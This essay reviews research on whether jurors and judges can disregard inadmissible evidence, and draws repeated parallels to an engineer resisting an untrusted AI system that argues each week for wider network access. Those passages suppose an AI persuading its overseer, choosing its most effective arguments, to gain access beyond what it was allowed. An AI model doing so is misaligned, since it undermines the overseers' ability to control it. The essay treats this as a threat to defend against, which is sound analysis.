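The prosecution's inadmissible evidence influenced jurors less when the judge explained that it was, for example, unreliable, hearsay or of "no bearing" on the case than when the judge gave no reason or said that someone had obtained it illegally. A wiretap experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers found a similar difference. A juror who wants to reach the right verdict has a motive to disregard unreliable evidence, but not reliable evidence that the police obtained illegally.

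Giving reasons does not always help, however. In one experiment in Sklansky's table, jurors disregarded a previous conviction only when the judge did not explain the law behind his ruling. Steblay and colleagues' result is also partly a comparison between studies that may have differed in other ways.

Lawyers on both sides of the debate cite this meta-analysis. Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* (2025) reprints part of a legal brief about a recorded police interrogation in which a detective tells the suspect, "I know that you were right there". The brief cites Steblay and colleagues to argue that no instruction could undo the damage, so the court should cut the detective's opinions from the recording. Sklansky cites the same paragraph of the meta-analysis to argue that instructions work. Both arguments have merit, since instructions help but do not work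 completely. If a court can remove the words before the jury hears them, that is better than even a fairly good instruction.

### Why an instruction might backfire

Psychologists have two main explanations for results like the one in Chicago. The first is reactance. A juror who feels the judge is restricting what she may think about might assert her freedom by giving the evidence more weight. If this is right, a forceful order to disregard the evidence should increase its influence more than a mild one.

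Sharon Wolf and David Montgomery found this pattern in 1977. Their mock jurors heard a police officer testify about what he saw on a stakeout. Jurors ignored the testimony when the judge only ruled it inadmissible, but used it when he also admonished them to disregard it. Sklansky points out that the objection to the testimony made little sense. The stakeout supposedly "did not legally extend to anything" the officer had noticed about the defendant. Jurors may have resisted the order because it seemed silly. That would still be reactance, but it would tell us less about how jurors respond to orders with a sensible reason.

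The second explanation comes from ironic process theory, which holds that people trying to suppress a thought keep watching for it, and this keeps it close to mind. Jurors have much else to think about during a trial, so they have less effort to spare for turning their attention away from the evidence. Sandberg and colleagues cite an experiment that tested this with a Stroop task, in which people name the colour of printed words and usually slow down when a word's meaning distracts them. People under a heavier mental load responded more strongly to the inadmissible evidence.

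In theory, emotional evidence should be especially hard to suppress. Sherman and Kim describe a 1997 experiment in which Edwards and Bryan told people to disregard either emotional evidence or more factual evidence. The emotional evidence kept more of its influence on their judgements. This fits the prediction, but it also fits Sherman and Kim's view that feelings outlast the beliefs that caused them. On that view, a juror might stop thinking about a gruesome detail entirely and still dislike the defendant.

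Neither theory explains why evidence can gain influence when nobody tells jurors to disregard it. Steblay and colleagues found that evidence gained weight when a lawyer objected to it and the judge allowed it anyway. In a 1978 experiment by John Reinard and Rodney Reynolds, sensational evidence biased verdicts only if a lawyer objected to it or the judge ruled it inadmissible. A lawyer's objection does not restrict what jurors may think, so it gives them nothing to rebel against and no thought to suppress, but it does show them that one side is worried. The Chicago jurors may have drawn the same conclusion when they saw how badly the defence wanted insurance kept out.

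Courts normally presume that an instruction to disregard evidence works, but they sometimes accept that it can draw attention to the evidence. Sandberg and colleagues describe the case of John Antonio Poole, whom a Michigan court sentenced to life in prison when he was 18. Poole argued on appeal that his lawyer had failed him by not objecting to an inadmissible statement in which Poole's uncle implicated him. The appeal court disagreed, because an instruction to disregard the statement would probably have drawn the jury's attention to it.

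### Suspicion and overcorrection

In 1997, Steven Fein and his colleagues had more success getting mock jurors to disregard information by making them suspicious of whoever had introduced it. In one study, participants read a newspaper article in which the defence lawyer questioned the press's motives for printing incriminating information about his client. In another, the defence lawyer objected to inadmissible testimony and questioned why the prosecutor had brought it up. In both studies, suspicious jurors convicted at about the same rate as jurors who had never received the information, while jurors given no reason for suspicion convicted more often.

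Suspicion may help because it makes people think about how the information reached them. A juror who asks why a prosecutor mentioned something may also ask what he left out, and so realise that the evidence was filtered. Discounting the evidence also now seems like her own idea rather than an order she doesn't understand. Sandberg and colleagues note that a lawyer could use this method but a judge could not, because judges must appear impartial.

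This is encouraging for the engineer, who is already suspicious of the AI system that wants wider network access. However, an average conviction rate that matches the never-exposed group's doesn't prove that jurors ignored the testimony and changed nothing else. A juror who thinks the prosecutor is playing tricks may also trust the rest of his case less. Her new doubts could happen to cancel out the testimony's influence. In a different case, they could outweigh it and lead her to overcorrect.

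Mock jurors sometimes overcorrect. In a 1998 experiment by Jonathan Freedman and his colleagues, pretrial news coverage did not raise conviction rates, but coverage followed by an instruction to disregard it slightly lowered them. The engineer could make the same mistake by rejecting a sound warning about a network fault because it came from the system.

### Jurors who talk to each other

Most mock jurors give their verdicts alone, whereas real jurors must discuss the case and usually have to agree. Discussion might help them disregard excluded evidence, since anyone who relies on it has to do so in front of people who heard the judge exclude it. Sklansky reports that when someone brings up inadmissible evidence in mock deliberations, other jurors remind her to set it aside.

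Most studies that compare mock jurors who deliberate with those who do not find that deliberation helps them disregard inadmissible evidence. In Jeffrey Kerwin and David Shaffer's experiment, an instruction to disregard police testimony seemed fully effective among mock jurors who deliberated and only partly effective among those who did not. Thomas Carretta and Richard Moreland found in 1983 that an instruction to disregard wiretap evidence reduced jurors' use of it, especially after they had deliberated. Only four of the tests in Steblay and colleagues' meta-analysis measured verdicts after deliberation, but these also suggested that deliberation reduces the influence of inadmissible evidence.

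In *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts*, Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981) showed 288 mock jurors a videotaped trial and collected individual verdicts before deliberation and group verdicts afterwards. Inadmissible evidence of guilt had no significant effect on convictions, but inadmissible evidence of innocence reduced them. It made no difference whether the judge stressed the defendant's rights or the importance of an accurate verdict. Perhaps jurors were unwilling to convict someone after hearing good evidence of innocence. If so, deliberation might not have helped them disregard it, because they might all have agreed that it should count.

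Discussion does not always keep jurors from using information they were told to disregard. In a 1966 study by Gerald Kline and Paul Jess, three of four mock juries followed an instruction to disregard news reports, but the fourth relied on the reports in reaching its verdict. Once a few jurors start using a piece of evidence openly, the others may feel free to do the same.

Reid Hastie and his colleagues watched mock juries deliberate and saw them apparently obey the judge, but warned that jurors might behave unusually well while social scientists are observing them. Jurors may also use evidence they never mention. A confession, for example, can affect how they interpret the defendant's behaviour, and they cannot correct one another because they all heard it. The engineer would get more help from a colleague who had not read the system's argument.

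### Four kinds of help at once

Sandberg and colleagues tried to improve on the plain instruction by combining several aids. In both of their studies, people read online about a man who had shot someone in a bar fight and claimed self-defence. The inadmissible evidence was an old criminal conviction. The researchers tested four additions to the judge's instruction:

- Participants promised at the start to disregard any inadmissible evidence.
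- They gave advice on how future jurors could disregard such evidence.
- The judge explained that the conviction was too old to be very relevant.
- The defence lawyer asked why the prosecution had brought up the conviction, and suggested it was because the state's case was weak.

The first study divided 322 people among 16 groups, one for each possible combination of four aids. According to Sandberg and colleagues, someone with no aids had a 48 percent chance of voting not guilty, compared with 60 percent for someone with all four. They concluded that using all four aids was best.

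The evidence for this is very weak. Of the 15 effects tested, only the interaction of all four aids was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Even if none of the aids did anything, 15 independent tests at the usual 0.05 threshold would produce at least one significant result 54 percent of the time.

The 48 percent also appears to be a mistake. The analysis used effect coding, which normally represents an aid as +1 when people receive it and −1 when they do not. With this coding, the model's starting value is an average over all 16 groups, and the 48 percent seems to be that average. The published coefficients, which estimate the effect of each aid and combination of aids, put the group with no aids at about 54 percent. Each group had about 20 people, so the difference between 54 and 60 percent is about one vote. The significant interaction compares groups that received an odd number of aids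 with groups that received an even number. Zero and four are both even, so it does not compare the group with no aids to the group with all four.

The second study was larger, with 624 people, and included a group that never learned of the conviction.

| What the participants received | Voted guilty |
|---|---|
| No mention of the old conviction | 43.5% |
| Conviction, no objection | 44.7% |
| Conviction, instruction to disregard | 46.5% |
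| Conviction, instruction and all four aids | 37.2% |

The four groups did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.371), but Sandberg and colleagues report that the package worked better than the plain instruction (p = 0.049). The second p-value comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The test is defensible because they recorded their prediction before collecting the data, but the usual two-tailed test gives p = 0.098. They also write that people who received the plain instruction were 1.47 times more likely to convict, but that figure is the odds ratio, and the conviction rate was 1.25 times as high.

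A more serious problem is that the conviction raised guilty votes by only about one percentage point, a difference easily explained by chance. Sandberg and colleagues present the failure of the plain instruction as a replication of earlier research, though they concede that the weak effect of the evidence might explain it. It almost certainly does, because there was almost no influence for the instruction to reduce.

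People who received the full package of four aids convicted about 6 percentage points less often than people who never heard about the defendant's old conviction. This difference could also easily be chance, but if it is real, the package either made people overcorrect or gave them another reason to acquit. A defence lawyer who says the state's case is weak gives jurors such a reason whether or not they know about the old conviction. To separate this effect from successful disregarding, researchers would need to add a similar attack on the prosecution to a trial that never mentions the conviction.

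Changing the wording of the instruction has not worked either. *Moral Foundations and Prejudicial Evidence* (McCowan, 2022) reports two experiments, one with 544 people and a sexual assault case and the other with 509 people and an assault and battery case. Some participants received a new instruction based on moral foundations theory, which holds that people differ in how much they care about values such as purity and respect for authority. The instruction was meant to help jurors notice when these values were biasing them, but it did not help them disregard the prejudicial evidence.

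### Whether imperfect is good enough

Sklansky thinks critics of instructions have set the standard too high. Jurors misremember testimony, witnesses lie and lawyers make mistakes, so no trial is free of error. He argues that courts should ask whether imperfect instructions add appreciably to the errors that trials already contain. If they don't, a judge can reasonably continue a trial after a witness blurts out something inadmissible, instead of starting again with a new jury.

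He also thinks the published experiments make instructions look less effective than they are. Some tested instructions that were bound to fail. In one simulated bank robbery trial, the judge told jurors to use the defendant's criminal record only to help them decide who had committed the robbery. A juror could follow that instruction and still reason that a man with a record was probably the robber, which is the inference the law is meant to prevent.

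Journals prefer positive results, and Sklansky points out that most of these experiments were looking for an effect of inadmissible evidence, so one in which the instruction worked could look like a failure. Publication bias is therefore plausible, but he infers it from how the studies were set up and from what psychologists have written about the law, not from a collection of unpublished studies in which the instruction worked. Steblay and colleagues calculated how many unpublished studies with no effect it would take to overturn their findings, and the numbers were large. Publication bias is therefore unlikely to explain all of the influence that remains after the instruction, but that influence could still be smaller than the published studies suggest.

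His conclusion that instructions often help is reasonable, but whether they help enough depends on the case. A small residual influence from the inadmissible evidence will hardly ever change the verdict when the other evidence is overwhelming, but it could decide whether someone goes to prison when the jury is almost evenly divided. It also consistently favours the side the inadmissible evidence supports, whereas many other errors in a trial, such as a misremembered date, might help either side.

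This makes the defence less reassuring outside court. In a trial, a judge decides what jurors may hear, the other side can answer it, and forbidden evidence usually gets in by accident. An AI system trying to get network access could present arguments every week and choose those most likely to work. Even if each argument had only a small effect on the engineer after she tried to disregard it, the effects would all push her towards granting access.

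Mock trials are also a rough guide to real ones. Sklansky says that comparisons have found no major, consistent differences in how mock and real jurors reason. But participants in Sandberg and colleagues' second study spent an average of eight minutes on a murder case, without any discussion. The study had no attention checks, and the verdicts had no consequences for a real defendant. One participant had reasonable doubts but voted guilty because someone had died.

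Sandberg and colleagues suggest that their package could work even better on real juries, which take longer and care more. This is possible, but caring more could also make jurors less willing to ignore evidence that someone is dangerous. Studies of real trials do little to settle this. The researchers who studied the Arizona juries expected jurors to struggle with instructions such as using a criminal record only to judge whether a witness was honest. They did not see this, but few of the 50 trials involved such instructions, which rarely concerned anything important. All 50 were civil trials, and judges rely on these instructions much more in criminal ones.

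## Experiments that separate inability from unwillingness

A juror who convicts because of a confession the judge has struck out may have tried to ignore it and failed, or may never have tried. Neither her verdict nor the average across jurors shows which happened. In the first version of the invented burglary trial, the judge's instruction removed a quarter of the confession's effect. Every juror could have tried to disregard the confession and partly succeeded, or a quarter of them could have disregarded it completely while the rest ignored the judge.

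Asking jurors afterwards whether they used a confession they were told to disregard is little help, because those who used it on purpose may not admit it and those who tried to ignore it may not know they failed. Some researchers have instead kept the information the same and varied how much people want to disregard it, or measured what people want before giving them the information.

### The same recording, excluded for different reasons

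Kassin and Sommers (1997), in *Inadmissible testimony, instructions to disregard, and the jury*, gave 81 mock jurors a murder case that included an incriminating wiretap. The judge told some of them to disregard the recording because it was too poor to rely on, and others to disregard it only because the police had obtained it illegally. Many jurors in the first group voted not guilty, and guilty votes were much more common in the second.

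If people could not disregard a confession, the judge's reason for excluding it should not have mattered. The jurors apparently cared more about reaching the right verdict than about following the rules of evidence. They were not necessarily being defiant. *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence* reports that neither of the two studies it describes found jurors stubbornly refusing to ignore evidence.

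However, the two reasons also changed how strong the recording was as evidence. Jurors could give no weight to a tape nobody could make out simply because it was poor evidence. The experiment therefore shows that people can, at least in this case, disregard evidence they have stopped believing, but not that the jurors who heard about the illegal wiretap could have ignored a confession they still believed, had they wanted to.

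Jurors may also want to use testimony because someone is trying to keep it from them. The working paper *Beyond Instructions to Disregard* (Wilson, Spellman and York, 2014) notes that the firmly admonished jurors in Wolf and Montgomery's stakeout experiment reported a stronger wish to consider the forbidden testimony. Wilson and colleagues also tested whether a lawyer's objection gives testimony more influence by interrupting the trial and fixing the testimony in jurors' memories. If so, any other interruption should have the same effect. But objections increased jurors' use of incriminating testimony, while random interruptions reduced it. Jurors were therefore probably influenced by the objection because they took it as a sign that a lawyer was worried.

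### Asking people whether they want to ignore it

In *Intentionally Biased*, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) applied this idea outside the courtroom. They suspected that people in the classic experiments on hindsight bias and the curse of knowledge had never accepted that they should ignore what they knew.

Dietvorst and Simonsohn's first study used Fischhoff's question about the war between the British and the Gurkhas. People who know the right answer to such a question usually overestimate how many others would choose it. When asked whether using the answer would make these predictions more accurate, 73 percent of participants said it would, according to Chicago Booth Review's *You Can’t Ignore What You Already Know—Unless You Really Want To* (2019).

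The second study was about Camerer and colleagues' experiment on company earnings. Participants read about two people, one with extra information about the company, who were estimating what others had predicted. The participants overwhelmingly expected the person with the extra information to be more accurate.

These beliefs have some basis, because people know some history and will usually choose a correct answer more often than a wrong one. Someone with no idea how many people would choose an answer should raise her estimate a little when she learns that it is correct, but she raises it too far. Part of hindsight bias, which is usually read as a failure to ignore the answer, may therefore be a reasonable decision to use it that people carry out badly.

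The losses of Camerer's traders also don't by themselves show that the traders were unable to ignore the actual earnings, even though they had money at stake. A trader who thinks the earnings make her more accurate will rely on them even more when she is paid for accuracy. Payment tests whether people can ignore information only if they know that using it will cost them money.

Neither study shows that people could have ignored the information, because someone can think an answer is useful and also be unable to disregard it when she has to. In the third study, which addressed this more directly, participants had to predict how another person would answer a multiple-choice question. Before they began, Dietvorst and Simonsohn asked them whether they would use the correct answer if they had it, and then randomly chose who would learn it.

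This gave them a comparison group that never learned the answer for each kind of participant. Among people who had said they would use the answer, those who learned it thought the other person was more likely to get the question right than those who didn't learn it. Learning the answer made no detectable difference among people who had said they would not use it. Dietvorst and Simonsohn conclude that the effect came entirely from people who wanted to use the answer.

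This is the best evidence that people can ignore what they want to ignore, but the participants were not assigned to want to use the answer or to ignore it. Those who declined to use it may have differed in other ways. They may have already known more about the question, so they learned little from the answer, or they may have been better at imagining what a stranger knows. Either would have reduced their hindsight bias even if they had wanted to use the answer. Saying in advance that they would not use it may also have made them more careful to keep their word, in which case being asked about their intention helped them ignore the answer.

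### Persuading jurors to ignore a confession they believe

In their fourth study, Dietvorst and Simonsohn tried to change whether people wanted to use the information. They ran an adapted version of the wiretap experiment with 571 participants. A man is accused of killing his ex-wife and her male neighbour, and the evidence is weak apart from an intercepted phone call in which he confesses. As in the original, more jurors voted guilty when the judge excluded the call for lack of a warrant than when he excluded it as unreliable. The researchers report that jurors' wish to use the call statistically accounted for the difference. This is only a correlation, and jurors may have wanted to use the call because they were already sure of the man's guilt.

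The judge then told some jurors what would happen if courts allowed searches without warrants, and guilty votes fell. Chicago Booth Review reports that the more fully the judge explained the rule, the more likely jurors were to disregard the call. The explanation didn't make the confession less believable, so it seems to have worked by giving jurors a reason to want to ignore the confession. It may also have made some jurors angry enough at the police to acquit in protest, which would lower guilty votes even if no one disregarded the call.

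Dietvorst and Simonsohn say that persuasion reduced the impact of the evidence. This is a weaker claim than saying that the persuaded jurors voted like people who had never heard the call.

*Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2024) made that comparison. Participants, roughly 80 to 90 per group, listened to about five minutes of evidence against a man accused of stealing $5,200 from his employer's safe. In some versions, the evidence included an illegal wiretap in which he admitted the theft. The percentages below follow from the reported odds.

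| What the participants heard | Voted guilty |
|---|---|
| No wiretap | 56% |
| Wiretap, no instruction | 94% |
| Wiretap, told to disregard it | 82% |
| Wiretap, told that it violated the defendant's constitutional rights | 83% |
| Wiretap, told that disregarding it is hard and asked to make an effort | 75% |
| Wiretap, offered money to vote like the majority of those who never heard it | 75% |

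All four ways of telling people to disregard the wiretap significantly reduced guilty votes, but none brought them down to 56 percent. The plain instruction removed about three tenths of the wiretap's effect, and asking people to make an effort removed about half. The differences among the four could easily be due to chance.

Explaining the legal reason worked no better than the plain instruction. This seems to contradict Dietvorst and Simonsohn, but the two studies gave different explanations. Engel and colleagues told participants that the police had broken a rule, while Dietvorst and Simonsohn told theirs why people would be worse off without the rule. A juror who thinks the rule protects criminals may need the second kind of explanation before she wants to follow it.

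The comparison with people who never heard the wiretap also has a weakness, because Engel and colleagues recruited them in an earlier round than the people who received instructions, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They did assign people at random within a single round for a version of the case that added an arson charge, and there the wiretap raised guilty votes from about 53 to 95 percent. The wiretap clearly had a very large effect, but it is less certain how much of that effect survived the instructions.

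### Paying people to disregard information

The last row of the table appears to test ability directly. Participants could earn 50 cents by matching the majority verdict of people who had not heard the wiretap, so they had no reason to use it for the sake of justice. Yet 75 percent of them voted guilty, compared with 56 percent of the people they were trying to match.

The payment gave participants a reason to vote guilty even if they disregarded the wiretap. A small majority of people who had not heard it voted guilty, so a participant who disregarded it perfectly and correctly predicted how others would vote should have voted guilty to collect the bonus. If everyone had done so, 100 percent of the votes would have been guilty. The actual figure of 75 percent therefore does not show whether people failed to ignore what they had heard.

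Selmeczy and Dobbins (2017), in *Ignoring Memory Hints*, designed a better payment scheme, though for a much simpler task. Students studied a list of words, then said whether each word on a longer list was old or new. Before most of the words, they saw the hint "likely old" or "likely new". The hints were right 75 percent of the time, and the students knew this. In some rounds they were supposed to use the hints, and in others to ignore them.

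The researchers realised that students might follow the hints on purpose, because ignoring them meant getting more answers wrong. So in the last two experiments, they gave students $5 for each round in which they were told to ignore the hints, and took some back in proportion to how much the hints had changed their answers. The table shows how often students correctly recognised old words. Each experiment had about 30 students.

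| Instructions | After "likely old" | After "likely new" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the hints | 87% | 60% | 27 points |
| Ignore the hints, unpaid | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Ignore the hints, paid | 74% | 71% | 3 points |
| Ignore the hints, paid, with checks that students read them | 80% | 78% | 2 points |

On average, payment nearly eliminated the hints' influence, and the small remaining differences were not statistically significant. This supports Dietvorst and Simonsohn, although the paid and unpaid students took part in separate experiments. The paid students also learned after one round how much the hints had affected them, which people outside a laboratory almost never find out.

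The averages hid some failures, however. Some paid students still followed the hints, while others went against them, answering "old" more often after "likely new". A student's shift on old words predicted her shift on new ones (r = 0.42 in one experiment and 0.65 in the other). If the hints had had no influence, both shifts would have been chance and therefore unrelated. Students who went against the hints lost money too, so they had probably tried to correct for an influence without knowing how large it was.

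The hints also affected how sure the paid students felt. When they correctly called a word new, their confidence averaged 82 percent if the hint had agreed and 79 percent if it had not. In the experiment that checked whether they read the hints, the figures were 87 and 82 percent.

Selmeczy and Dobbins used a mathematical model of decisions to look for the source of this remaining influence. In the model, a person gathers evidence from memory until she has enough to answer "old" or "new". A hint can give one answer a head start before she sees the word, or it can change how she interprets the evidence as it comes in. When students used the hints, the hints seemed to do both. When students were paid to ignore the hints, only the head start clearly remained. Psychologists have not firmly established that these are separate processes, but the result suggests that motivated people may control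 how they interpret evidence better than they control what they expect before seeing it.

Two students covered the hints with their hands to protect their $5. The researchers excluded them from the analysis because not reading a hint is different from reading and ignoring it.

### What unwillingness does not explain

Dietvorst and Simonsohn go too far when they write that people "simply do not want to ignore such information". People lean towards feedback they knew was false before they heard it, a number from a wheel of fortune can change their estimates, and a video can influence viewers who know it is fake. Unwillingness does not easily explain these effects, because people have no obvious reason to want to use the information in these cases.

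Unlike a wiretap or the answer to a quiz question, the information in these cases may affect people without their noticing. A juror knows when she is counting a confession as evidence and can decide to stop, but she can't simply decide to stop an expectation from changing how she hears the next witness. Wanting to disregard information probably helps most when people can see how they would use it, and much less when it affects them through a feeling of familiarity or an idea of what is normal.

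This is hopeful for the engineer who sincerely wants to ignore an untrusted AI system's argument for wider network access. Much of the failure in the courtroom experiments may come from people who thought they had good reason to use what they heard. The engineer has good reason to ignore the argument. In that respect she resembles the participants who said beforehand that they would not use the correct answer, and who showed no detectable hindsight bias.

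But the system's argument, unlike the answer to a quiz question, might include reasons to use it. If she finds those reasons convincing, she will use the argument on purpose, like the people who thought the answer would make them more accurate. She will not feel that she has failed to disregard it, because she will no longer want to disregard it.

How well the engineer resists the system's argument may depend on why she resolved to ignore it. Mock jurors disregarded evidence most readily when the judge said it was unreliable, but if the engineer ignores the system only because she expects its arguments to be bad, a convincing one removes her reason. She would need a reason that still applies when the argument convinces her, just as the rule about warrants applies even when the confession is true. One such reason is that a system capable of misleading her could also produce an argument in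 which she can find no mistake.

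## Studies of judges and other trained experts

Judges know what the rules of evidence are for, which gives them a reason to disregard evidence that the rules exclude. American law also relies on them to do so. In a bench trial, where a judge decides the case without a jury, she often has to hear evidence before she can rule it inadmissible. The Supreme Court wrote in *Harris v. Rivera* (1981) that judges "routinely hear inadmissible evidence that they are presumed to ignore".

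Wistrich and colleagues give reasons to doubt that judges can disregard inadmissible information. Judges see far more of it than jurors do, they usually decide alone, and they may be so sure they can ignore it that they don't try to avoid it. About a third of American civil trials are bench trials, so the question matters in practice. The researchers tested 265 sitting judges at five training conferences. The judges' average time on the bench ranged from 7 to 14 years across the conferences.

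### Five things the judges did not ignore

The judges read and decided short invented cases. For each case, some judges read only the admissible facts, while others also read information they were not supposed to use. In most of the cases, the judges who saw this information ruled on whether to exclude it before deciding the case. No group was told to treat the information as admissible, so the experiments measure only the influence it still had when judges were supposed to disregard it.

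In the first case, judges had to set damages for a schoolteacher who had lost his right arm after a delivery truck hit him. In the scenario, they had also presided over failed settlement talks, where some of them heard the teacher's lawyer demand a particular sum. The materials included a reminder that settlement discussions are not evidence.

| Demand the judge had heard | Judges | Average award | Median award |
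|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | $1,396,000 | $600,000 |
| $175,000 | 53 | $612,000 | $500,000 |
| None | 37 | $808,000 | $700,000 |
| $10 million | 38 | $2,210,000 | $1,000,000 |

Both demands had a statistically significant effect, but the averages exaggerate its size. A few judges made very large awards, so the averages of the two groups that heard no demand differ by almost $600,000, even though those groups read nearly identical cases. The low demand reduced the median award by a sixth, and the high demand raised it by about two fifths.

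The next table gives the other six cases. The right-hand column covers the judges who excluded the information or, in the last row, had to rule as if they did not know it.

| Information to ignore | Decision | Never saw it | Had to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's talk with his lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 25 of 45 (56%) | 7 of 24 (29%) |
| Complainant's sexual history | Convicted of sexual assault | 27 of 55 (49%) | 7 of 35 (20%) |
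| Plaintiff's old convictions | Median damages | $500,000 (43 judges) | $400,000 (61 judges) |
| Facts the government had promised not to use | Gave the minimum sentence | 12 of 12 (100%) | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| Confession taken after a request for a lawyer | Convicted of robbery | 9 of 51 (18%) | 11 of 53 (21%) |
| What a search had found | Found probable cause | 11 of 46 (24%) | 13 of 47 (28%) |

A consultant claimed that, over breakfast, a film studio's owner had promised him a producer credit. The owner was now in a coma and could not deny it. In a taped, privileged conversation, the consultant told his lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for the credit, which severely damaged his claim. Some judges wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw from the case, and one drew an extra box marked "recuse self" and ticked it.

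In the sexual assault case, a student said she had refused a man at a party, and he said she had consented. The excluded testimony described her as promiscuous and fond of rough sex with strangers. Wistrich and colleagues had tried an earlier version on other judges, but they couldn't usefully compare verdicts because hardly any judges convicted, even without reading the testimony. However, judges who had read it were more confident in their acquittals.

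The old convictions belonged to a mechanic with a crippled arm, who had swindled retired people out of their savings more than a decade earlier. The result in his case is the weakest of the five, since the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.075). The sentencing result is statistically stronger, but the difference is small. A drug offender had agreed to cooperate and then revealed that he had helped to make methamphetamine, which a 15-year-old girl had tried out. Judges who refused to count this against him gave him an average of 86 months. The others gave him an average of 78 months, after the researchers excluded one judge who went below the minimum.

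A third of the judges who heard the tape ruled it admissible, as did about a quarter of those who read the sexual history. The right-hand column excludes these judges, so those who remain are not a random sample. I expect this hides some of the influence of the sexual history, though, because judges who thought it irrelevant were probably more willing to convict in the first place.

Wistrich and colleagues think the information influenced the judges without their realising it. They argue that a sense of justice could not explain why judges awarded less after a low demand and more after a high one. But a judge might reasonably treat a demand as evidence of what the plaintiff thinks his injury is worth, and the researchers concede that the demand is "at least arguably relevant". A judge might also use the tape deliberately to stop a dishonest claim. As with jurors, the results do not show whether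 the judges were unable to ignore the information or chose to use it.

### A confession and a car full of drugs

The last two rows of the table are surprising. In the robbery case, the suspect asked for a lawyer twice, but the police kept questioning him, and he wrote a confession that included a detail only the robber could have known. Of the 54 judges who read the confession, 53 excluded it, and those 53 convicted about as often as judges who had never seen it.

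In the other case, a police officer outside a rock concert thought he smelled burnt methamphetamine in a parked car. He recognised the smell from a demonstration several years earlier. The judges had to decide whether he had probable cause, meaning good enough grounds to expect a search to turn up evidence of a crime. Some judges ruled on his request for a warrant. Others learned that he had already searched the trunk and found ten pounds of methamphetamine and a gun used in a murder that evening, and they ruled on whether the court could admit this evidence. Knowing what the search had found had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions about probable cause, although hindsight bias should have made the search look better justified.

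Neither result proves that the influence was zero. The researchers calculated that the search experiment had an 87 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 30 percentage points, but only a 57 percent chance of detecting one of 20. The confession figures are compatible with anything from a 12-point drop in convictions to an 18-point rise. The confession probably influenced verdicts less than the sexual history did, but it could still have led some judges to convict.

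The finding about police searches has since held up in a much larger sample. *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2011) reports three experiments with 900 state and federal judges, who again made similar rulings whether or not they knew what the police had found. Knowing the outcome did, however, distort their estimates of how likely the search was to succeed.

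The judges' success is a little less certain because the two groups answered different questions, one about granting a warrant and the other about a search without one. A judge who disapproves of an officer for not seeking a warrant first might demand stronger grounds for the search, and this could cancel out the influence of what the officer found.

### Why those two cases?

Both cases involved constitutional rights, but Wistrich and colleagues doubt that judges try harder when the Constitution is at stake. They see no reason why judges would take attorney-client privilege less seriously.

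The researchers find it more plausible that judges are careful when a higher court might overturn them. Appeal courts often review rulings on probable cause and convictions that follow a disputed confession. They rarely change an award of damages, and the prosecution cannot appeal an acquittal. This explanation fits all seven results, but the researchers thought of it after seeing them and say that testing it would take more data.

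Some interview evidence counts against the idea that judges become less careful when they have less reason to fear correction. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use evidence that police had gathered in good faith under a faulty warrant. Defendants then had less reason to challenge warrants, so judges had less reason to fear correction. For *In the Absence of Scrutiny* (2013), Gulati, Knight and Levi interviewed roughly thirty federal magistrate judges and found no sign that they had become less careful. However, judges are unlikely to tell an interviewer that they have stopped reading warrant applications closely. Reading an application carefully is also a different task from ignoring the result of a search.

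Wistrich and colleagues also suggest that judges use rules of thumb in the search case. A judge may have a settled habit of refusing to approve a search when an officer offers little more than a claim to have smelled drugs. She can follow that habit without considering how likely the search was to succeed, so her ruling is unaffected even if hindsight has distorted her sense of that likelihood. The 2011 experiments fit this explanation well, because hindsight changed judges' estimates but not their rulings. Gulati and colleagues also describe the judges' handling of warrants as highly ritualised, as one would expect if they follow a routine.

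If rules of thumb protect judges, hindsight should still mislead them where they have no such rule. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes an experiment with 84 German judges that supports this. The judges had to decide whether someone had been negligent, which depends largely on whether he could have foreseen the harm. Hindsight distorts estimates of what was foreseeable, and the judges who knew the outcome judged differently from those who did not.

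The confession needs another explanation, since judges have no rule of thumb for how much evidence is enough to convict a robber. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may have known the confession was affecting them and demanded stronger proof to compensate. If so, the two groups matched closely because two errors happened to cancel out. The wording of the question may also have helped. Judges had to decide whether they would convict "based solely on the evidence admitted at trial", and that evidence was thin: a similar car, a similar build and a cashier who thought they recognised a voice. A judge could go through this list and see that it fell short, but would have no comparable way to check whether $500,000 is too little in damages for a lost arm.

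### Judges and lay people side by side

Few experiments have given judges and lay people the same case. Landsman and Rakos (1994), in *A Preliminary Inquiry into the Effect of Potentially Biasing Information on Judges*, gave both groups a civil claim in which the defendant had made safety improvements after an accident. Courts usually exclude such evidence so that companies will not hesitate to fix a hazard. The evidence influenced the judges even when they read that another judge had ruled it inadmissible, and it influenced them about as much as it did adults eligible for jury service.

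This is the most direct evidence that legal training does not help, but it concerns only one kind of evidence. The judges also had to accept a colleague's ruling instead of making their own. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that the judges may have resented this and therefore given the evidence more weight.

Judges seem to be better than mock jurors at disregarding illegally obtained confessions. In Kassin and Sommers's wiretap experiment, 24 percent of mock jurors convicted without the recording, compared with 55 percent of those told to disregard it because the police had no warrant. Among the judges in the robbery case, the corresponding figures were 18 and 21 percent. The cases differed, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that judges accept the reason for the rule while many lay people don't.

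There may be a similar difference over searches. Wistrich and colleagues cite two studies in which the outcome of a search influenced mock jurors. In Marshall, Brank and Groscup (2024), *Search and Reflect*, participants were more likely to find probable cause for a vehicle search when they knew what it had turned up.

Training seems to offer much less protection against numbers. In 2006, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack asked German legal professionals to sentence a shoplifter. The participants first rolled a pair of dice, loaded to total 3 or 9, to set the prosecutor's sentencing demand in months. Those who rolled 3 gave an average sentence of about 5 months, and those who rolled 9 gave about 8. The anchoring index is roughly 0.4, close to the result for the wheel of fortune.

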